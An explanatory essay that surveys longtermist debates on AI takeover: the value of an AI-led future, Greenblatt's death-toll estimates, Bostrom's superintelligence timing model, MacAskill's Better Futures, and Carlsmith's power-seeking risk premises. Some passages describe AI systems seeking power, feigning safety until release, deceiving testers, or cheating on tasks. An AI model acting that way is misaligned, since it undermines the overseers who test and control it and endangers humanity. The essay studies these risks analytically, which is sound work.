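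The critic also expected thoughtful humans to converge, after long reflection, on views close to the critic's own, and expected AI systems to do so less. Two civilisations that were both trying to create good experiences might disagree so much about which experiences are good that one would achieve less than a hundredth of what the other could, by the other's standards. Another participant, Rohin, offered a simple model. In it, a million possible sets of values fit human moral concepts, and humans and AI systems each end up with a random selection of those sets. Rohin already knows that the human selection includes his own values. If the AI selection contained a thousand sets, the chance that it included his would be one in a thousand. The model is unfair to Barnett in one way, because it treats every set of values as equally likely, while AI systems trained on human writing would presumably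 be more likely to pick up common values than rare ones.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also considers the view that the human species should continue for its own sake. On that view, replacing humanity with AI systems would be a total loss, however happy those systems were.

Human control could also go badly. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than humans do. But a human or AI that seized power would probably be worse than the average human or AI, so this doesn't show that an AI takeover would be better. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, argued in a guest post for Forethought that people should deliberately hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, which would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. People could do this and still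 try to prevent a takeover, since they would choose which AI systems to trust.

### How many people would survive a takeover

MacAskill agrees with Barnett that AI would still settle space after disempowering humanity, but thinks it matters greatly who guides that expansion. This explains the gap between two estimates he gave in May 2026, in comments on Hutchinson's post. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever reaching the stars below 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation above 50%. He added that the chance of an event whose effect people could predict is lower, though not by enough to change his view.

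The 50% is not an estimate of the risk of AI takeover, because other events could also change the value of the future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in that value, meaning how widely the possible futures differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

He estimates that humans would have perhaps an 80% chance or more of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowered them, because keeping them alive would take so few resources. Present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system, and the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. An AI could also take power without killing everybody. So humans would survive if a few AI systems had even a slight reason to keep some of them alive, such as nostalgia, scientific curiosity,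 or a promise made to win human allies during the takeover.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and an expected death toll of about half of all people. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

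In his account, most of the risk of extinction comes from industrial growth. AI systems expanding as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and kill everyone as a by-product. Sparing humans would probably delay this growth by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to pay that price, either because they cared about humans or because somebody else, such as aliens they later met, would reward them for it. He also thinks there is a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI systems might be impatient, or trapped in an industrial race with each other, or might simply never get round to it. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

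85% × 80% = 68%.

Greenblatt then allows for AI systems that care more strongly, or that don't want to grow quickly, and estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Survivors might have to live in shelters on a ruined planet.

People might also die in the takeover itself. Weaker AI systems would have more reason to kill on a large scale, because they would find it harder to win otherwise, and failed attempts along the way could be deadly too. If industrial growth did not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a small risk that AI systems would actively want humans dead. Altogether he expects extinction in 25% of takeovers and the death of about 35% of people, on average, in the rest:

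25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, thinks an AI takeover would probably kill either less than 5% of people or more than 95%, so the average death toll may be an unlikely outcome.

The estimate depends heavily on Greenblatt's first step, an 85% chance that AI systems would care at least a little about humans. A reader of Redwood Research's notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who managed to make AI care about humans in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover. Replacing 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, lowers the chance that a slight motive saves humanity from 68% to 10%.

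Greenblatt doesn't think such disagreements should change what most people do, because the survivors would still have lost control of the future. The disagreements matter more to someone who counts only people alive today. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the safety spending that Greaves and MacAskill imagined would save a life for $125. If it had the same chance of killing only half of humanity, saving a life would cost $250.

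### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they set aside everyone who might be born later. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

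In the simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Successful superintelligence cures ageing, so that everyone's chance of dying in a given year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

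(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The 97% limit depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives, and on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future at 3% a year, for whom 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33. The limit then falls to 44%. With the same discounting, it rises to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good.

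People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the present death rate (2.5% a year, which gives 40 years of life), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and g the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but 2.5% of people die before they can benefit from it. Bostrom's formulas imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

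(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g).

This risk does not depend on how dangerous AI was at the start. A higher initial risk means a longer wait for the same final risk. The table shows the formula's results without discounting.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
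| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work is fairly slow, because very fast work soon removes the danger, while very slow work brings little benefit to those who die waiting. Adding the 3% discount rate to the case of a 50% risk and 5% progress lengthens the wait from 9 years to 15, because the centuries of life that people hope to gain count for less. A better life after the launch usually shortens the wait. Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less the more they already expect to have. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and such caution makes the best wait somewhat longer.

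Bostrom's fuller models separate the time before AGI from a pause after it, when developers have the system but haven't released it widely. Before AGI, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use its help, so Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year, until the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly, even sooner than would happen by default, and then pause for between a few months and a few years.

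A fixed pause is a crude rule, and Bostrom also models one that responds to evidence. The developers begin with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. Even tests this weak help, because developers can launch sooner after several passes and wait longer after several failures. But they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

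The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

A real pause might differ from the one in the model. Governments might exempt military projects, developers might continue in secret, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to spend its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months long.

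### Objections to the model

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not imply support for any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In reply to readers, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered, but he thinks it could be part of a better view.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this restriction in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) as a "deniability clause". He argues that Bostrom can disown the conclusion whenever somebody objects, while policymakers may take it literally. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before Bostrom completes the other one.

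The restriction greatly changes how long a delay is justified to reduce risk. If safety work removes 5% of the risk each year, then under the undiscounted model, launching at a risk of 32% is better than waiting another year to lower that risk by 1.6 percentage points. *Astronomical Waste* implies that a total utilitarian should be willing to wait 16 million years for the same reduction.

Häggström also doubts that the model captures what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he thinks most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. His argument leaves out grandchildren who are not yet born.

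A heart patient can consent to an operation or refuse it, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Bostrom has since replied that an analysis of the odds can inform the decision regardless of who should make it.

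Expected life years also don't show who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent in the simplest model to a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the plan, and for people who care about later generations the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

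The result also depends on how many people would survive a takeover. Since misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, Bostrom suggests that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be 100%. Suppose a takeover is certain and kills half of humanity, the share Greenblatt expects. If the survivors live for another 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 700. If they get no new medicine and live only the 40 years they would have had anyway, it falls to 20. The takeover would be worth it only if the survivors lived for more than 80 years each, and an AI with only a slight motive to keep humans alive might not cure their ageing.

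Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that other medical advances will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then make sense, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years. He thinks such advances are more plausible if AGI is still decades away. But he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so his main results assume that people will keep dying at the present rate until superintelligence arrives.

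## Whether to aim at survival or at a better future

Bostrom's timing model treats every launch that people survive as equally successful. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously, and that in most of them humanity would achieve only a small fraction of what it could have. In *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series from August 2025, he argues that longtermists should put about as much effort into improving the future as into ensuring that humanity survives.

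### The two-factor model

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill separates two ways of making the future go better. *Surviving* means getting through this century without an event that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* is the value humanity can expect to achieve if it does survive, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two:

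chance of surviving × share of possible value achieved

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future that, if it does, achieves 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, while doubling the share of value achieved to 20%, at the same risk, would raise it to 16%. Raising that share from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. He says these example numbers are close to his own views, since he puts the chance of survival above 80% and the share below 10%.

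Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives a range of estimates that they consider reasonable. The second row of the table adds the illustrative case.

| Chance of surviving | Share achieved if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from achieving the full share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
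| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of roughly 100. Flourishing is the larger problem whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the share of its potential that a surviving humanity would achieve, so the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, put the risk of extinction this century at about 90% without one. Someone who agreed with him, and who thought a surviving humanity would achieve half of its potential, would gain 0.45 of the possible value by removing the risk and only 0.05 by perfecting the future.

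The 10% needs more defence than the 80%. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth, and ask how it could fall far short of the best possible future. It might be far too small, if a galaxy of flourishing lives would be billions of times better. Its citizens might own conscious computer programs and treat them as today's companies treat software. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and build machines that feel bliss but know and love nobody, or refuse to build them when bliss is all that matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply, so if there were five and humanity got 60% of the way on each, it would achieve only 8% of what was possible.

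A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. So a low share requires both a narrow target and future people who don't aim at the best outcome, or who aim at it and miss.

Saying that a future has only 10% of the best future's value is a more radical claim than it sounds. By definition, such a future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction soon, so anyone who values a happy, peaceful future at less than 10% must prefer that gamble to it. In the symposium, MacAskill described a wonderful society that stays in the solar system until the Sun dies. A classical utilitarian would give up that society for a slightly better than one in 10²² chance of an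 ideal civilisation around all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach. He said this seemed to him the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism, but that views on which extra happy people matter less and less are also really problematic, and that he has no positive view he is excited about. Moorhouse and MacAskill looked for a plausible moral view on which a near-best future is easy to reach, and found it surprisingly hard to construct one. Still, the very low shares come mostly from moral views on which a future's value depends almost entirely on its size.

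MacAskill and Trammell have another argument, which does not depend on size. A world that needs saving is probably a badly run world. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a 19% share of possible value, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a 1% share. On average, the share is 10%. But if somebody's work really did prevent a catastrophe, the chance that the world is badly run is 38/(38 + 2), or 95%. The expected share is then

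95% × 1% + 5% × 19% = 1.9%,

so saving the world is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. They concede that the correlation could run the other way. If computers can run minds far more efficiently than anyone now knows, AI takeover is more likely, but the future that people save by preventing it is also more valuable.

### Whether anyone can improve the future

The table compares the value of completely solving each problem, which nobody can do. A donor needs to know how much the next million dollars would achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on, so these roughly cancel out. Taken literally, that would leave flourishing about 100 times as good a use of money as survival. MacAskill claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark", citing his doubts about tractability.

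They think flourishing will stay neglected because people care more about staying alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. On that basis, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of everyone in the country dying by 0.1 percentage points, whereas hardly anybody would pay to have distant galaxies put to good use. Toby Tremlett, who organised the symposium, doubted this use of the figure because officials designed it for choosing between much smaller safety projects. The popularity of survival also gives people who work on it more allies.

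Many survival problems have technical fixes that one company or foundation can pay for, such as stockpiles of masks or research on alignment. Giving rights to AI systems or dividing up space would take laws, often international ones, and some powerful people would lose out. Early work on these problems may also turn out to be irrelevant, or come too late if AGI arrives within three years. But MacAskill and Trammell recall that a decade ago they were very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it. Now dozens of organisations do. They hope to repeat this by starting with small versions of the large problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who owns minerals on asteroids, which might set a precedent for who owns other star systems. However, the growth of AI safety shows only that a field can absorb people and money, not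 that it has reduced the risk of takeover, and it gives donors little evidence about whether rules for asteroids would still matter in a million years.

### The case against Maxipok

MacAskill and his co-author Assadi turn the same idea against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action changes these to P′ and K′. Its total effect is

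(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Someone who follows Maxipok looks only at the first.

In their main example, terrorists can make biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5% less valuable at all future times. If K is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore lowers the value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, yet following Maxipok would mean forming it. Forming it would be the better choice only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

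Maxipok would still be a good rule if trajectory impact were always tiny. It would be if every future were either nearly worthless or extremely good, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In support of it, Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would improve until it approached the best possible path. A society that could reach 1% of the possible value would then eventually reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

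Economic reasoning partly supports Bostrom. People soon run out of ways to spend money on themselves, so the very rich might spend nearly everything else on moral causes, even if they cared about them only slightly. But they might choose the wrong causes, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, since no amount of wealth can satisfy everyone if many people each want to be the richest person alive.

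Dichotomy might also be true because value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. That limit would have to be within their reach but well above the value of the present world. Worse, suffering seems to have no such limit, because a hell ten times the size seems about ten times as bad. If a happy solar system is nearly as good as things can get, a future that used all 10²² star systems to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave that future more than a one in 10²² chance would have to conclude that human survival is bad on balance.

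Finally, the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing. The evidence is thin and mixed. Some people report hours of joy worth years of ordinary life, but most people in MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls would refuse a coin toss between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic, and argue that Dichotomy would fail even if the best use were that much better. If groups with different values divide up space, and the group that has found the best use gets 30% of the territory, the future achieves about 30% of the possible value. Giving that group slightly more territory would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe.

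This is a strong argument against treating Maxipok as exact, but a weaker one against using it as a rule of thumb, as Bostrom proposed. The world-government example depends on the reader knowing that the loss is 5% and permanent. If the government instead collapsed after a thousand years without lasting effects, and civilisation lasted a billion years, the loss would be 5% of a millionth of the future's value, far less than the 1% gained by preventing extinction.

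### Whether anything except extinction lasts

Many longtermists doubt that anything people do now, apart from preventing extinction, will still matter in a million years. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of actions fade, often within years. In the symposium, Mogensen said that extinction is permanent, while people keep changing their values and institutions. He asked MacAskill whether the case for aiming at better futures depends on some event soon that permanently fixes those values and institutions.

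MacAskill agreed that most of the long-term effect occurs through such events, which longtermists call lock-in. He thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in the Forethought series, MacAskill explains how lock-in might happen. A government that dominated the world could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and store copies of it in many places. If people suspected that later versions of the AGI had drifted, they could reload the original and ask it, as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton about a constitutional dispute. A ruler could also become immortal, or design a population that never wanted to rebel. In space, distance might make star systems so easy to defend that whoever settled them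 first could keep them. A ruler would not need all this technology at the start, because ten secure years might be enough to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and those twenty for another forty.

He also argues that human extinction matters less than it seems, because another species on Earth would probably take humanity's place. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at about 50%. If the chance of a replacement species on Earth is also 50%, the region has only a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less, if the replacements would be as good as humans. Mogensen finds it plausible that no other species on Earth would develop a culture that accumulates technology, in which case human extinction would matter considerably more.

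People who doubt that anything other than extinction has lasting effects cannot easily make an exception for AI takeover. The long-term reason to prevent a takeover is that a civilisation of AI systems would be worse than a human one, and being confident of that means judging the quality of a distant civilisation. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept this judgement but call it hopeless to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

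Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, said that those who expect the time of perils to end usually appeal to settlement in space, where no single disaster could reach everyone. But he argued that settlement would protect ideas and institutions in the same way. Hutchinson doubted that the first settlers would keep their advantage, because later, faster spacecraft might overtake them.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter, accepted that some changes last forever but denied that this makes them worth working for. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens is permanent, a campaigner who helped to pass it probably only made it happen sooner. Grilo thinks such work brings a change forward by perhaps three to ten years. The same could be true of a campaign for AI rights or fair rules in space. MacAskill's mechanisms do not answer this objection, because they explain why an outcome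 would last but not whether anyone's work would change it.

Most of recorded history supports the sceptics. MacAskill replies that past rulers all died and could not choose what their successors believed. Hutchinson accepts that her intuitions may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

### The Existential Choices debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before *Better Futures* appeared, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on this choice. Users marked on a scale whether the next available person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. In *Announcing*, the post that set the terms of the debate, Tremlett (2025) wrote that people in the movement had mostly switched from talking about longtermism to talking about extinction, which left out projects to improve the long-term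 future.

The terms caused confusion immediately because "we" meant all intelligent life from Earth, so it did not count as extinction if AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore put most work on AI risk on the "better future" side, whereas MacAskill's two-factor model puts preventing a worthless AI takeover under survival. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted as if extinction meant the death of all humans. Two people who agreed about everything could have voted at opposite ends of the scale. Greenblatt asked which of his outcomes counted as extinction. He ranked a misaligned takeover below the destruction of all life on Earth, because aliens might use this region of space if life on Earth were destroyed, and he thought they would have preferences closer to his than the AI systems would.

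In the comments that Tremlett collected, many people who favoured preventing extinction did so because they saw no good way of improving the future. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, wrote in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) that improving good futures was "probably higher importance, but much less tractable". Tremlett agreed. He was also uncomfortable about shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Tyler John supports work on the long-term trajectory, but in the symposium he gave the roughly held and admittedly cynical view that attempts to change it are long-term power grabs by people with particular values.

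MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society could steer itself towards a very good future without deciding in advance what that future would be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. This avoids imposing one vision of the good, but someone would still have to decide who takes part in the reflection.

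### Those who expect a bad future

MacAskill and Trammell assume that the future would be good on average if we survive. If it would be bad, raising the first factor in their model, the chance of survival, would lower the future's expected value. For example, if a surviving future would be worth −5% of the best feasible future, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value from −4% to −5% of the best feasible future.

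Several people in the debate thought this was the actual situation. John Salter judged the far future on the current path to be bad on average, so reducing the risk of extinction only makes that future more likely. Charlie Harrison feared that people might treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. Groff thought the future would probably be good but did not think the case for this was robust. The main argument for optimism is that people who set out to spread happiness could do it nearly as easily as they could expand without that aim, but the historical record is ambiguous. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, which would make the world no better overall than it was centuries ago.

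Others reached a similar priority through their ethics rather than a forecast. A negative utilitarian, who thinks only reducing suffering matters, has no reason to keep humanity going for the sake of future happiness. Michael St Jules sees no value in bringing future beings into existence for their own sake. In his view, extinction would harm the billions of people who died in it, but a surviving civilisation might contain an astronomical number of beings whose lives could go well or badly. He would therefore give priority to those future beings.

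Colbourn asked Salter why he did not try to increase the risk of extinction. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing. St Jules pointed out that a pessimist could follow those rules and still argue against working to prevent extinction. Few pessimists were confident that even this was right. An anonymous participant who suspected that preventing extinction does harm noted that animals might go on suffering on Earth for millions of years without humans, and that the aliens who eventually settled this region of space might be no better than humans.

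The most extreme danger on the flourishing side is an s-risk, the longtermist term for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill says preventing s-risks may be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how much anyone can do about them. They fall under flourishing in his model because they make the future worse without ending it, although his essays are mostly about making good futures better.

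### The turn towards concentrated power

Hutchinson found three changes that might justify longtermists' shift in focus from extinction to extreme concentration of power. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, when it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Today's models can work out what somebody wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, people can often understand why, as when a model cheats to finish a task.

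AI has also improved continuously and fairly fast. If it had gone from useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have had time to plan how to control it. If it had taken many decades, governments could have adapted. At the actual pace, ambitious people may have enough time to make plans before governments can stop them. The US government is also in a worse state than she would have expected. It opposes AI safety legislation and is less respectful of the separation of powers.

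She thinks these are good reasons for some shift, but suspects that less respectable ones also contributed. The struggle over OpenAI's board drew attention to the ambitions of AI executives, and American politics has made defending democracy feel urgent. Longtermists have also gained allies who care little about the distant future and find a power grab more believable than extinction, which gives longtermists a reason to talk about power whether or not it matters more. She now gives higher priority to risks that would not cause extinction, but still worries that she changed her view partly because others were doing the same.

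In his reply, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled human takeovers. If that is right, some of the shift could be a sensible correction by people who have not changed their minds about which danger is worse. He also cited a very small survey at a summit that February as evidence that priorities had moved. Tobias Häberli thought the shift had started from an unusual point, because he remembered more talk of positive visions a decade earlier than in 2023 or 2024.

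Matthew Rendall suggested that longtermists had become less sure that survival is desirable as they paid more attention to s-risks and wild animal suffering. Hutchinson doubted this because longtermists were already discussing both before 2015. She also thought the strongest arguments for taking s-risks seriously concern misaligned AI, so those arguments would not lead anyone to worry more about human rulers.

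The two dangers can also make each other worse. A reader named Bella pointed out that a dictator might hand more and more control to AI systems to stay in power, which would make an AI takeover easier. Measures such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies help against both dangers.

In other cases the remedies conflict. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, MacAskill said that many people who worry about existential risk favour quite intense concentration of power. They reason that if any of a dozen groups could release a deadly virus or a misaligned superintelligence, a single strong authority might be the safest way to get through the dangerous years. He does not think this view is insane, but he prefers to spread power widely, because a lone ruler would probably have the wrong values and nobody to argue with. He would rather see several democracies build superintelligence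 together, since one democracy might well turn authoritarian and a coalition is unlikely to. On the figures in his world-government example, spreading power would justify one extra percentage point of extinction risk, but not six.

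## Estimates built by multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Weighing the danger of concentrated power against that of AI takeover requires some idea of how likely a takeover is. None has ever happened, so there are no past cases to count. Many longtermists instead break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have occurred, and multiply the results.

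The best-known calculation of this kind is Carlsmith's, made for Open Philanthropy in April 2021. He set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith first estimates a 65% chance that people will be able to afford to build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070, relying partly on forecasts by his colleagues. Such an AI can plan, model the effects of gaining power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as hacking or military strategy. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, would not qualify, because it plans well but models only the board.

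Next, people need strong incentives to build such systems (80%). Many valuable jobs seem to require planning. Even where they don't, training a planner may be the cheapest way to do the work, or planning may emerge as developers make their systems more sophisticated. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt was that companies might automate these jobs with collections of narrow systems that don't plan, even when combined.

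Carlsmith was less sure that alignment would be hard enough to cause trouble (40%). His premise was that an AI that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets after release would be much harder to build than one that misbehaves but still looks good enough to release. He expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances, but the premise doesn't require that. Alignment could be hard because developers select AI systems by their measured behaviour and don't directly choose their goals, and because a system might pretend to be safe until its release. But Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless the AI deceived its testers, who would be watching for that.

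He gave a 65% chance that, if all this is true, misaligned systems seeking power would do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Careless developers would probably release unsafe systems first and pressure everyone else to follow. But smaller accidents should have warned people by then, and companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.

Carlsmith put the chance that the damage would then grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity at 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is far short of disempowerment, since by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. A disaster might also lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power. But Carlsmith feared that such corrections would fail if AI improved too quickly, or if safe systems were so much more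 expensive or less capable that careful developers fell behind.

Finally, Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he admitted that he had not thought much about this premise. Someone who shares Barnett's view of AI civilisations would choose a much lower number. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone leads to good values, since a program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

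The product is

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%.

Out of a hundred possible futures, 35 avoid catastrophe because nobody can build the systems in time, 13 because nobody has a strong reason to, and 31 because safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. About 14 include a trillion-dollar disaster, and humanity regains control in eight of those.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit the premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity. He also tried low and high values for every premise, which gave results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

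When he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he did not say which premises had changed. Earlier arrival of the technology cannot fully explain the increase, because even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. He had probably also become more worried about alignment, about how people would respond to failures, or about paths to catastrophe that the premises don't cover. Raising both of his 40% figures to 57% would have doubled the result.

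### How others filled in the premises

Twelve reviewers, mostly philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, responded with their own estimates. The lowest overall figure was 0.00002%, from Thorstad, who doubts that AI systems would seek power in the way the argument requires, and the highest was more than 77%. The median was about 3%, a little below Carlsmith's figure, but the mean was about 17% because three reviewers gave 30% or more.

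The company Good Judgment then put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. FTX's charitable fund had started this project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. The forecasters first reviewed the report alone. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

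The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with those of Carlsmith and four reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eli Lifland, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 30% | 25% | 65% | 77% |
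| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 15% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
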